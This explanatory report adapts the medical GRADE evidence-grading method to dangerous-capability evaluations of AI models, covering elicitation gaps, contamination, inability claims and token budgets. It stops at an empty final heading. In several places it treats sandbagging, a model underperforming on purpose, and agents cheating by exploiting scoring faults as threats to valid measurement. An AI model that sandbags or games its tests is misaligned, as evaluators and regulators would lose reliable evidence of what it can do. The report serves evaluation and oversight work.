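# Grading the evidence from dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models with an adapted GRADE method

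## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the GRADE method

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers test mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for skill at breaking into computer systems. The results help developers and their regulators decide who may use a model and under what restrictions, so they need to know how far to trust those results. Medicine has long used a method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) for the same kind of question about treatments. It is used to judge how certain we can be of a claim, given all the studies that bear on it.

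### Forms of evaluation

Question sets are the simplest form of evaluation. An evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions, and a program usually marks the answers. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reading the biology literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, about the practical know-how of a virology laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that such tests are broad and repeatable but capture little of the back-and-forth of a real attempt at misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, a test also stops distinguishing between models once many of them score near the top.

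In an agent task, the model gets a goal and some tools and works through many steps on its own. Cybench, for example, is a collection of hacking tasks for agents. Some evaluators now also give models long, messy jobs in the real world. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), these evaluations usually consist of a small number of runs, a human may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the capability under test, and researchers read the logs closely instead of relying on one score.

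In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists take the role of an adversary. A virologist might ask the model to plan an experiment or to tell good research ideas from bad ones. According to Zhang, experts who did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 found that it multiplied a researcher's efforts but offered no truly novel insight. Experts can follow up on leads, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. But the outcome depends on who the experts are, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has, and a red team that finds no dangerous capability has not shown that the model lacks one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also criticizes the published reports because few of them measure what a motivated person could have managed with ordinary web search.

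Human uplift trials provide that comparison. Uplift is the change in what people can achieve with access to the model, and a trial measures it by giving one group the model and another group only the usual resources. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested biology novices on computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds typically did one coding or agent task each. According to Zhang's summary, novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with internet search alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), at the time the largest and longest trial of its kind, tested novices in a physical laboratory. The models helped them start tasks and get further through the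 protocols, but did not raise the share who finished in the time allowed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The two trials seem to measure the same thing but had very different results, so decision-makers need a way to weigh them together.

It also matters whether the developer has already added guardrails. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates evaluations of maximal capability, which come before the guardrails and use every available aid, from evaluations of safeguards, which come after. A model with guardrails may refuse a question it could otherwise answer, so tests without guardrails provide the direct evidence of capability.

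### What depends on the results

By Zhang's count, twelve leading developers had published safety policies by April 2026. These policies are if-then commitments. If an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a stated level of capability, the developer adds specified protections or holds the model back. The decision threshold is the level at which a developer or regulator would act differently.

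Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, places the model at CB-1 but short of CB-2, a judgment the company holds "with some uncertainty". Fable is available to the public and has safeguards that block certain biology and hacking tasks. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations.

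Such safeguards can also affect harmless use. When Anthropic launched the first version of Fable in June 2026, it sent queries on some topics to a less capable model. It warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's hacking ability to do serious damage. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, some of them harmless. Anthropic kept the same split in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI also uses thresholds. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), one group of biological evaluations serves a "High" threshold and another serves a "Critical" one.

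A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download cannot reverse that decision, because nobody can recall or monitor the copies. Developers also have legal duties. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to share how they govern and reduce risks, and the EU's AI Act has documentation and transparency requirements. Developers make most of their disclosures in model cards, which normally include evaluation results.

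### Elicitation, scaffolds, contamination and model families

A validity threat is anything that can make a test result misstate what the model can do, and weak elicitation is a common one. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, by prompting, tools, more computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance a model could give and its performance on the test. Suppose one evaluator gives a model five attempts at each problem and another gives it a hundred, and both count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The second evaluator will usually report a higher score for the same model. Zhang points out that which score is more relevant depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has.

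A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its work. In a hacking test, the scaffold might pass the model's commands to a practice computer, return the output, and keep notes on what the model has tried.

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers, in training or during the test. If someone posts a virology exam online with its answers, and a developer trains a model on text from that website, the model can score well on the exam by recall alone. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, keeps its test items private for this reason.

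A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage of architecture, data and training methods, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. These similarities make it tempting to compare related models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, and the company judged Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the chemical and biological tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

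### How GRADE rates evidence

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* traces the method to 2000, when people unhappy with the grading systems then used in health care began an informal collaboration. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it, including Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews (structured surveys of all the studies on a question). *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that the guidance became scattered and partly outdated over two decades. Core GRADE addresses this by restating the guidance in seven parts, published in the medical journal *The BMJ*.

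GRADE rates a claim, and it does so against the whole body of evidence. No single study gets a rating. Certainty, in the GRADE Working Group's definition, is certainty that a true effect lies on one side of a threshold or inside a range. Reviewers begin by naming a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome, the format that Guyatt (2025) sets out in *Core GRADE 1*. They collect the studies and then rate each outcome separately. One set of trials can therefore give high certainty that a drug prevents deaths and low certainty that it improves quality of life, perhaps because many patients dropped out before they answered the questionnaire. If a panel wants one overall rating, it usually takes the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*

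GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives wording for each level. At high certainty, a reviewer writes that a treatment has an important benefit, at moderate that it likely has one, and at low that it may have one. At very low certainty, the reviewer writes that they are very uncertain.

The starting rating depends on study design. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike in everything else. Observational evidence starts at low because patients and doctors choose the treatment, so sicker people may cluster in one group, and statistical adjustment cannot be relied on to remove such differences, as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4*. Practice varies a little. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National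 Health and Medical Research Council, starts non-randomised trials at high as well. Some newer tools require reviewers to count the lack of randomisation as a bias later in the process, and Guyatt and colleagues expect the final ratings to be the same either way.

They also describe a case in which a comparison group is unnecessary. Hardly anyone suffers a perforated bowel in a given month without a procedure causing it, so a database of more than 97,000 people who had colonoscopies was enough to establish a rate of 0.85 perforations per 1,000 as reliably as a rigorous trial.

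From the starting level raters can move down, usually by one or two levels for each serious problem. GRADE sorts the problems into five domains:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as assessors who knew which patients had the drug.
- Inconsistency: results that differ between studies for no clear reason.
- Indirectness: patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the claim.
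- Imprecision: too little data to place the effect on one side of the threshold.
- Publication bias: studies that never appeared because of what they found.

However many problems there are, the rating cannot fall below very low.

Raters can also raise their rating of observational evidence. If the studies have no serious bias and the treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, raters consider adding one level, and if it changes the risk more than fivefold, they consider adding two. Hidden differences between groups rarely produce effects that large. For example, babies who sleep on their fronts have 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who sleep on their backs (interval 2.98 to 6.68), which Guyatt and colleagues consider worth one level. Another reason to raise the rating is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect, but a gradient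 can mislead. Several studies once found that pancreatic cancer rose with coffee drinking, when the real cause was smoking and heavy smokers drank more coffee. The GRADE Working Group also lets raters take account of remaining biases that would have worked against the observed effect.

GRADE rates recommendations as strong or conditional, on a separate scale from certainty, because a recommendation depends on more than how certain an effect is. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) lists the other factors as the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, what patients value, and, from the standpoint of a whole population, cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity. For example, a panel may be sure that blood thinners prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat and still hesitate to recommend a newer, more expensive one, because the money might do more good elsewhere. If the panel expressed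 that hesitation by lowering its certainty rating, readers could no longer tell whether the evidence was weak or the benefit was not worth the price. The two ratings are related, since strong recommendations generally need high or moderate certainty. But separating them would suit AI developers, because a company may be only moderately certain that a model is dangerous and still have good reason to restrict it.

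### A worked example: corticosteroids in pneumonia

An example in *Core GRADE 2* shows how much a rating depends on the exact claim. A review pooled randomised trials of corticosteroids, a class of anti-inflammatory drugs, in patients who had caught pneumonia outside hospital. The best estimate was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the drugs than without. The 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, ran from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Because the trials were randomised, the evidence starts at high certainty. If the other four domains raise no concerns, only imprecision can lower that rating.

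Raters first choose a threshold. It can be zero, if they only want to know whether the drugs save any lives, or the minimal important difference, which is the smallest effect that patients would consider important. Where the best estimate falls relative to the threshold determines which claim they are rating. They then check whether the interval crosses the threshold.

If the minimal important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000, the best estimate of 29 exceeds it, so the claim is that corticosteroids bring an important reduction in deaths. But the interval extends down to 6, which is below 10, and raters therefore lower certainty one level, to moderate. If the minimal important difference is 5, the whole interval exceeds it and certainty stays high.

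| Threshold (fewer deaths per 1,000) | Claim | Does the interval (6 to 52) cross it? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drugs reduce deaths | No | High |
| 5 | The reduction is important | No | High |
| 10 | The reduction is important | Yes | Moderate |
| 60 (invented) | The reduction is too small to be important | No | High |

The last row is not in *Core GRADE 2*. No reasonable panel would call 59 lives per 1,000 unimportant, but applying the same rules to the same data gives high certainty in what sounds like the opposite conclusion. Readers therefore learn very little from "high certainty" unless they also know the threshold.

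### From patients to models

A threshold such as CB-1 or CB-2 could serve the same purpose in rating evidence about an AI model. Much of the rest of GRADE is harder to apply. The method developed around comparisons of one treatment with another, and among dangerous-capability evaluations only uplift trials regularly make that kind of comparison. A question set or an agent task typically gives a score for one model, with no control group. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), a review of 11,628 publications, did not use GRADE for a similar reason. GRADE rates certainty in an estimated effect, and the review did not estimate any effects.

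The clinical checklists for bias are also poorly suited to studies of AI models. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review that compares specialised machine-learning models with general-purpose ones, rejects them because they presuppose a treatment effect. It replaces them with a checklist of six headings, including contamination control. When the reviewers applied this checklist to 43 studies, 55% of the 258 ratings were "unclear" because the source did not contain the necessary information.

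*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of how machine-learning systems divide work between models, adapts all five GRADE domains. Its descriptive findings about the literature start at high certainty. Claims that one approach outperforms another start at low certainty, and all of them ended at low or very low. However, the review dealt with benchmarks of ordinary performance, and nobody appears to have published a full adaptation for dangerous-capability evaluations. The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE" approaches, so any such adaptation is a proposed extension and has to justify its own rules.

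Some of those rules have no obvious counterpart in medicine, so GRADE has to change when the object of study is a model rather than a patient. A model may have seen the test in training, and it may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score also depends on how the evaluator elicits its capabilities and which scaffold they choose. Next year's pneumonia patients will be much like this year's, but a developer may replace its model within months or even weeks. Often the claim that matters most is that a model cannot do something. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that it warned that clear answers to such questions might soon be unattainable.

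## Stating the claim and choosing the starting level of certainty

A claim such as "this model can hack into company networks" must be more exact before anyone can rate it. It could refer to the model with or without its safeguards, to one attempt or a thousand, and to networks with or without people defending them. The same test results could strongly support one version of the claim and hardly support another.

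### A question format for models

GRADE reviewers specify a claim by naming a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. The proposed adaptation for AI models keeps these four parts but changes what goes into them.

The model takes the place of the patients. Reviewers give its exact version and list its active safeguards, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model but could get different results on a hacking test. Elicitation takes the place of the treatment and covers the prompts, scaffold, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and any further training. The comparison might be people with ordinary web search, an older model or nothing at all. The outcome consists of a task, a success criterion and a decision threshold.

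Uplift trials need less translation into GRADE's terms because their participants are the population and access to the model is the intervention. Reviewers only have to add the model's version, its safeguards and any training participants had in using it.

An evaluation of a single model always needs a threshold other than zero. *Defining ranges for certainty ratings of diagnostic accuracy* (Hultcrantz, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) discusses the same problem with medical tests. Reviewers who compare two tests can ask whether one detects more disease than the other. With only one test, they have to decide what level of accuracy counts as high, and that depends on how the test will be used. A test that finds 97% of cases may be extremely accurate for one condition but not accurate enough for another. Reviewers can avoid the decision by rating how sure they are that the true accuracy lies inside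 the confidence interval, but they may then express high certainty about a very imprecise result. Similarly, an evaluator could be highly certain that a model solves between 5% and 70% of hacking tasks (invented figures).

It also helps to write two questions, one about the threat and one about the test. Hooijmans, de Vries and colleagues (2018), in *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*, do this for animal experiments. They first write a question about patients and then derive one about animals. In their example, the first question is whether probiotics help people with severe pancreatitis, and the second is about laboratory animals with induced pancreatitis. Some outcomes differ too, because researchers can remove and examine an animal's whole pancreas. An evaluator of AI models could do the same, as in the invented example in this table.

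| GRADE element | Counterpart for a model | Question about the threat | Question about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Exact version and safeguards | Model A, downloaded and stripped of its safeguards | Model A, final version, safeguards off |
| Intervention | Elicitation and tools | A criminal group with a month and $10,000 of computing | One scaffold, a command line, 50 attempts per network |
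| Comparison | People without the model, another model, or none | The same group without Model A | None |
| Outcome | Task, rule for success, decision threshold | Enters at least one defended company network | Takes control of at least one of ten practice networks |

Every difference between the last two columns is a possible reason to lower certainty for indirectness. If the claim is that a model cannot do something, the threat question also needs a date, because people may find better ways to use the model after its release.

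### One success or reliable success

If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts at a task, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95^50), but only about a 6 in a million chance of succeeding four times in a row (0.05^4). Evaluators could therefore truthfully report either that the model can do the task or that it nearly always fails.

The calculation only works if 5% is the success rate on one particular task. If a model always solves the same five tasks in a 100-task test and never solves the rest, its average is also 5%, but after 50 attempts at every task it would still have solved only five. Evaluators therefore need to publish the success rate for each task.

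Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far the two outcomes diverge on easy questions. Their benchmark has 544 questions, grouped in families of four close variants, on skills such as counting objects in a picture, following strict formatting rules and doing simple arithmetic. The researchers built each family from a question that people find easy but that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.

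They then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when succeeding at least once was enough. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The gap between the "at least once" and "consistently" scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

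Because the researchers picked questions that a model had already gotten wrong, the gap is probably wider than it would be on a random set of easy questions. The figures cannot be applied to weapons or hacking tasks, which are much harder. But they show that a model with a nearly perfect single-try score can still perform unevenly, and that small error rates add up in long jobs. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job only 54% of the time.

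The outcome to rate depends on the attacker. Someone trying to break into a server can usually see whether an attempt worked and can often try again with little effort, so one success in 50 may be enough. Reliability matters more for a novice who follows a model's advice in a laboratory, because the novice may not notice a wrong answer for weeks and every failure uses time and materials.

### Capability claims and inability claims

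A capability claim is that a model can reach the decision threshold, and an inability claim is that it cannot. A success is usually much better evidence of capability than a failure is of inability, and GRADE's treatment of studies without a control group helps to explain why.

Guyatt and colleagues start the evidence from such studies at low certainty and almost always lower it to very low, because without untreated patients nobody can tell what the treatment changed. They make an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer, such as the bowel perforations in the colonoscopy study, because reviewers know that a control group would have almost no cases.

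A verified success by an AI model looks similar. Suppose an agent takes control of a practice network and reads a secret file that the evaluators planted there. Random commands would almost never achieve this, so even without a control group, one success is strong evidence that the model can succeed at least once under those conditions.

The analogy fails when success without the model is common. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is very weak evidence of capability. It also fails for uplift, because a novice who designs a working experiment with a model's help might have managed it with a search engine.

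Evaluators must also rule out other explanations for a success, such as the answer appearing in the training data, the agent exploiting a fault in the scoring, or a human stepping in at the crucial moment. A success should count as verified only if someone has confirmed the end result and checked the logs for these problems. Even then, the evidence differs from that in the colonoscopy study in two ways. A perforation is itself the harm patients want to avoid, whereas a break-in on a practice network only stands in for a real one. The colonoscopy database was also large enough to give a reliable rate, which a single success cannot do. The exception therefore justifies a high starting level for a narrow claim, but raters still have to work through the other domains before they accept a broader one.

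The colonoscopy argument does not apply to repeated failure, because failures are common whether or not the model has the capability. A capable model can easily fail because of poor prompts, too few attempts, a missing tool, a safeguard that made it refuse, or sandbagging.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list what evaluators have to assume before they can treat a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety. They have to assume that they have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that their elicitation was adequate, and that any dangerous model would be able to pass the tasks they chose. The last assumption is wrong if an attacker can reach the same goal without the tested skill. A capability claim requires the converse assumption, that a model that passes the test can do the dangerous task. These last two assumptions might both be wrong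 for a virology exam, since a model could pass it and be of little use in a laboratory, or fail it and still give good help with one crucial step.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is people misusing the model. This is easier if evaluators can test a version without safety training and train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model that might cause harm on its own, evaluators must bring out nearly its full capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that this has been done. They say regulators should halt development if a developer cannot justify its assumptions. GRADE would treat that as a recommendation, separate from the certainty rating.

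Medicine allows high certainty that a drug has little effect, but a drug trial tests a stated dose and the claim is about that dose. A claim that a model can't do something usually covers anything an attacker might try, which is why the adapted method treats failure differently. Reviewers could narrow the claim to "Model A took over none of the ten practice networks in 50 attempts each with this scaffold", which needs far fewer assumptions but would be much less useful to a regulator.

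The direction of a bias also matters. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of malaria trials that tested adding the drug primaquine. Lack of blinding would have made clinicians more likely to blame primaquine for any symptoms. The trials still found no more side effects with the drug than without it, so the reviewers did not lower their certainty that it causes no important increase. By the same reasoning, weak elicitation should not lower certainty in a capability claim, because the model succeeded despite it. Contamination is also no reason to doubt an inability claim if the model failed questions whose answers were in its training data.

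### Earlier adaptations of GRADE

Several groups have already adapted GRADE to evidence other than treatment trials. For questions about prognosis, meaning how often something happens to a group of patients, GRADE guidance starts observational evidence at high certainty, because random assignment matters less when the question is not about a treatment's effect. Cochrane's *Applying GRADE to prognostic evidence* says that reviewers often have to work from studies without a comparison group, but that observational studies can still give robust estimates of how likely an event is. *Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis* (Iorio, Spencer and colleagues, 2015) covers event rates in broad categories of patients. A model's score on a question set is a similar kind of rate.

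Hooijmans and colleagues also start randomised animal experiments at high, even though rats are very different from patients. They account for this difference under indirectness, which they assess first between the experiments and the question about animals, and then between animals and patients. The final rating can still be low. In the probiotics example, which drew on three studies of 102 rats, the odds of death with probiotics were 0.54 times the odds without them, but the interval ran from 0.24 to 1.22 and so was compatible with no effect. The rating fell two levels for risk of bias and imprecision combined and another for indirectness, which left it at very low.

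Other reviews of animal research have had similar results. *Bone physiological adaptations to whole-body vibration in mouse models* gives only low or very low ratings, which it describes as common for preclinical studies. *Marine-Derived Natural Compounds in Respiratory Diseases* treats indirectness as inherent in evidence from animals.

In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues base the risk of bias for a mathematical model, such as an epidemic simulation, on the model's credibility and the certainty of its inputs. The inputs as a whole cannot rate higher than the least certain one that materially affects the result. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* likewise starts simulation results at the lowest certainty among the main inputs. Some estimates of AI risk have the same structure. If an estimate combines a hacking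 score with a guess about how many criminals would use the AI model, the guess may limit the rating of the whole estimate.

*Developing WHO guidelines* argues that any type of evidence can in principle be used in GRADE, and that simulations need relatively few changes to the method. It also recommends that modellers should not be the only people who judge a model's credibility. The same rule would be sensible for AI developers, who often evaluate their own products.

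*Not Every Input Needs Everything*, the closest precedent for AI evaluations, is unclear about its starting levels. Its methods section starts performance comparisons at low, but the caption of its results table gives high as the starting level for ratings. The reviewers rated one comparison low after raising concerns about risk of bias and indirectness. That rating is two steps down from high, whereas even one step down from low would have led to very low. The reviewers therefore seem to have followed the caption, at least in this case. Of the eight findings in the table, one ended at moderate, three at low and four at very low. The moderate finding only describes how most of the systems choose between their components.

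### Proposed starting levels

The starting level should reflect what a study design cannot rule out, and raters should assess everything else under the five domains. The levels below apply this principle to each form of evaluation. They are a proposed extension of GRADE and not part of its guidance.

| Form of evaluation | Capability claim | Inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | High, if the score is well above guessing | Low |
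| Agent task or long real-world job | High, if someone has verified the success | Low |
| Expert probing | High for a verified result, low for a general opinion | Low |

| Form of evaluation | Claim that access does, or does not, produce important uplift |
|---|---|
| Randomised uplift trial | High |
| Uplift study without random assignment | Low |

An estimate that combines several results starts at the lowest rating among the results on which it depends.

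Evidence from question sets starts at high certainty for claims about capability, even though answering questions is far removed from causing harm. Raters account for that gap under indirectness, as Hooijmans and colleagues do for rat studies, so the final rating for a claim about real harm may be much lower.

Inability claims start at low certainty because some untried method might have worked, however hard the evaluators tried, just as hidden differences between groups might explain an observational result. If the evaluators also skipped obvious steps, such as testing the model without safeguards, the rating falls to very low. Raters could raise an inability claim by one level, by analogy with GRADE's rule for large effects, if the evaluation had no serious bias and the model fell so far short of the threshold that no known improvement in elicitation would close the gap. Without such a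 rule, an inability claim about a plainly weak model could never be rated higher than one about a model just below the threshold.

A randomised trial can start at high certainty even for a claim of no important uplift, but that claim covers only what people can achieve under the stated conditions. The broader claim "This model could not help anyone" is an ordinary inability claim and starts at low certainty.

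The claim that a model has a dangerous capability and the claim that it lacks that capability can both have low certainty. If a model fails after little elicitation, the failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability and no evidence that it has it.

### Assigning each threat to one domain

Guyatt and colleagues warn that raters can penalise one flaw twice, because some checklists for risk of bias include items that belong under indirectness or imprecision. The checklist in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* includes variation between repeated runs, which could also count as imprecision. The paper leaves that item out of its overall judgment of bias, which reduces the risk of double counting. But it also leaves out contamination, which a rating of evidence on dangerous capabilities would have to count somewhere.

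This proposed table gives each validity threat one domain. The last column follows from the direction of the error.

| Validity threat | Domain | Likely error in the score | Claim it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold or other elicitation too weak | Risk of bias | Too low | Inability |
| Sandbagging | Risk of bias | Too low | Inability |
| Safeguards that block answers in a capability test | Risk of bias | Too low | Inability |
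| Contamination | Risk of bias | Too high | Capability |
| Cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring | Risk of bias | Too high | Capability |
| Scaffolds that disagree for no clear reason | Inconsistency | Either | Both |
| Scaffold unlike an attacker's | Indirectness | Either | Both |
| Test task unlike the real harm | Indirectness | Either | Both |
| Results from another model version or family | Indirectness | Either | Both |
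| Too few tasks or attempts | Imprecision | Either | Both |
| Unpublished results | Publication bias | Depends on what is missing | Depends on what is missing |

Core GRADE treats selective reporting as publication bias if researchers leave out an outcome altogether, and as risk of bias if they report the outcome but choose the most convenient of several analyses. Running five scaffolds and publishing only the best score as if it were typical would count as risk of bias.

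To avoid double counting, raters lower a rating only once for any one fact. They first check whether the starting level already accounts for that fact. Then they compare the evaluation with the two written questions. They classify the problem as risk of bias if the evaluators answered their own test question poorly, and as indirectness if they answered it well but the threat question is about something else.

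For example, a scaffold may not give the model internet access. If the test question specified access, the omission is a bias, because the model could have done better under the conditions the evaluators meant to test. If the evaluators deliberately tested without access but a real attacker would have it, the omission makes the evidence indirect.

Disagreement between results counts as inconsistency only if raters cannot explain it. If a model solves 20% of tasks with a crude scaffold and 60% with a good one (invented figures), the difference in scaffolds explains the disagreement. Lowering certainty for the crude scaffold and again for the disagreement would count the same flaw twice.

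Guyatt and colleagues describe a similar case in a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.41 days in trials at high risk of bias and by 1.00 day in trials at low risk. The trials at low risk carried 69% of the weight, so the reviewers relied on those alone and did not lower their certainty. Raters of the AI model could likewise use the 60% result and set the other aside.

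Reviewers can also count the same evidence twice in a claim's favour. Brozek and colleagues warn them not to treat one mathematical model as several just because different studies ran it with different inputs. Similarly, ten reports of one AI model's score on one public question set are not ten independent confirmations, particularly if they all used the same scaffold.

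## Risk of bias from weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The size of the error is the elicitation gap:

elicitation gap = best attainable score − observed score

"Best attainable" has to be defined for a particular attacker, because an intelligence agency can try far more set-ups than an amateur can. Suppose an attacker could use any of three set-ups, with which the model would solve 20%, 35% and 50% of a set of hacking tasks (invented figures). If the evaluator tried only the weakest one, the gap between the observed score and the best attainable score is 30 percentage points. The observed score is a lower bound on what the attacker could get from the model as long as the attacker could also use the evaluator's set-up, because the best of several set-ups is at least as good as any one of them.

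A score is not a reliable lower bound on a model's capability if the model has seen the answers or cheats. The bound can also fail if evaluators adjust their prompts until they fit the particular test questions, or if they give the model help that the attacker would lack. In a small test the model may score too high by luck, which raters treat as imprecision. Without these problems, any error in the score makes it too low, which matters for claims that a model lacks a capability.

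### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the usual ways to elicit better performance from a model in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators can prompt the model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, pick the best of several answers, or have several copies criticise each other's work. According to AISI, research has found that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, cites work by the evaluator METR, which found that changes in elicitation mattered much more than changes in model version on certain agent tasks.

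A single feature of the scaffold can affect a model's performance. OpenAI reports in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold summarized earlier work, which kept the important details available to the model.

A model may also underperform because the company hosting it runs it with a shorter memory or in a compressed form, and evaluators may not notice the problem from the overall score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences.

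### Computation per attempt

Evaluators usually measure an agent's computation in tokens, the fragments of words it reads and writes, and most cap the number it can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the model could have finished them.

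In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger inference budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model made ten separate attempts at every task, five of them with feedback on its answers. The table compares scores at the usual budget, or at the top of the usual range, with scores at the extended budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
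|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the benchmark's own scale) |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. The software benchmarks gained little, but their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench barely improved with extra tokens even though its usual budget is tiny. AISI suggests that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

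Hacking fits that description. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier runs in which ten models had up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at 71 hacking challenges. All ten were still improving at the cap. The researchers estimated the rate of improvement from the last doubling of the budget:

rate = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

They treated growth of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak. Suppose a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 42% at 50 million. Because the tokens doubled, the growth rate is 2 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or 2 ÷ 0.301, which is about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. The score is still rising, so an evaluator should report 42% as a lower bound.

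A cap on tokens can hide a large amount of capability. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking challenges needed at least 10 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled human roughly 2 hours. The estimate rose to roughly 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. On two larger practice networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

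AISI knew that its 2.5-million-token cap and simple scaffold understated what models could do, but kept both so that it could compare models. A fixed cap can also distort comparisons, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. AISI's estimate of the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with a higher cap.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that scores eventually levelled off as computation increased, for models from every release period it examined. But the largest useful computation budget has grown over time, so the point where last year's models stopped improving is a poor guide to where this year's will.

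A score may also overstate what a laboratory novice could get from a model if the model resubmitted answers with feedback, because a novice often gets no feedback. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and on most benchmarks one correct answer was enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they were not.

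### Refusals and fine-tuning

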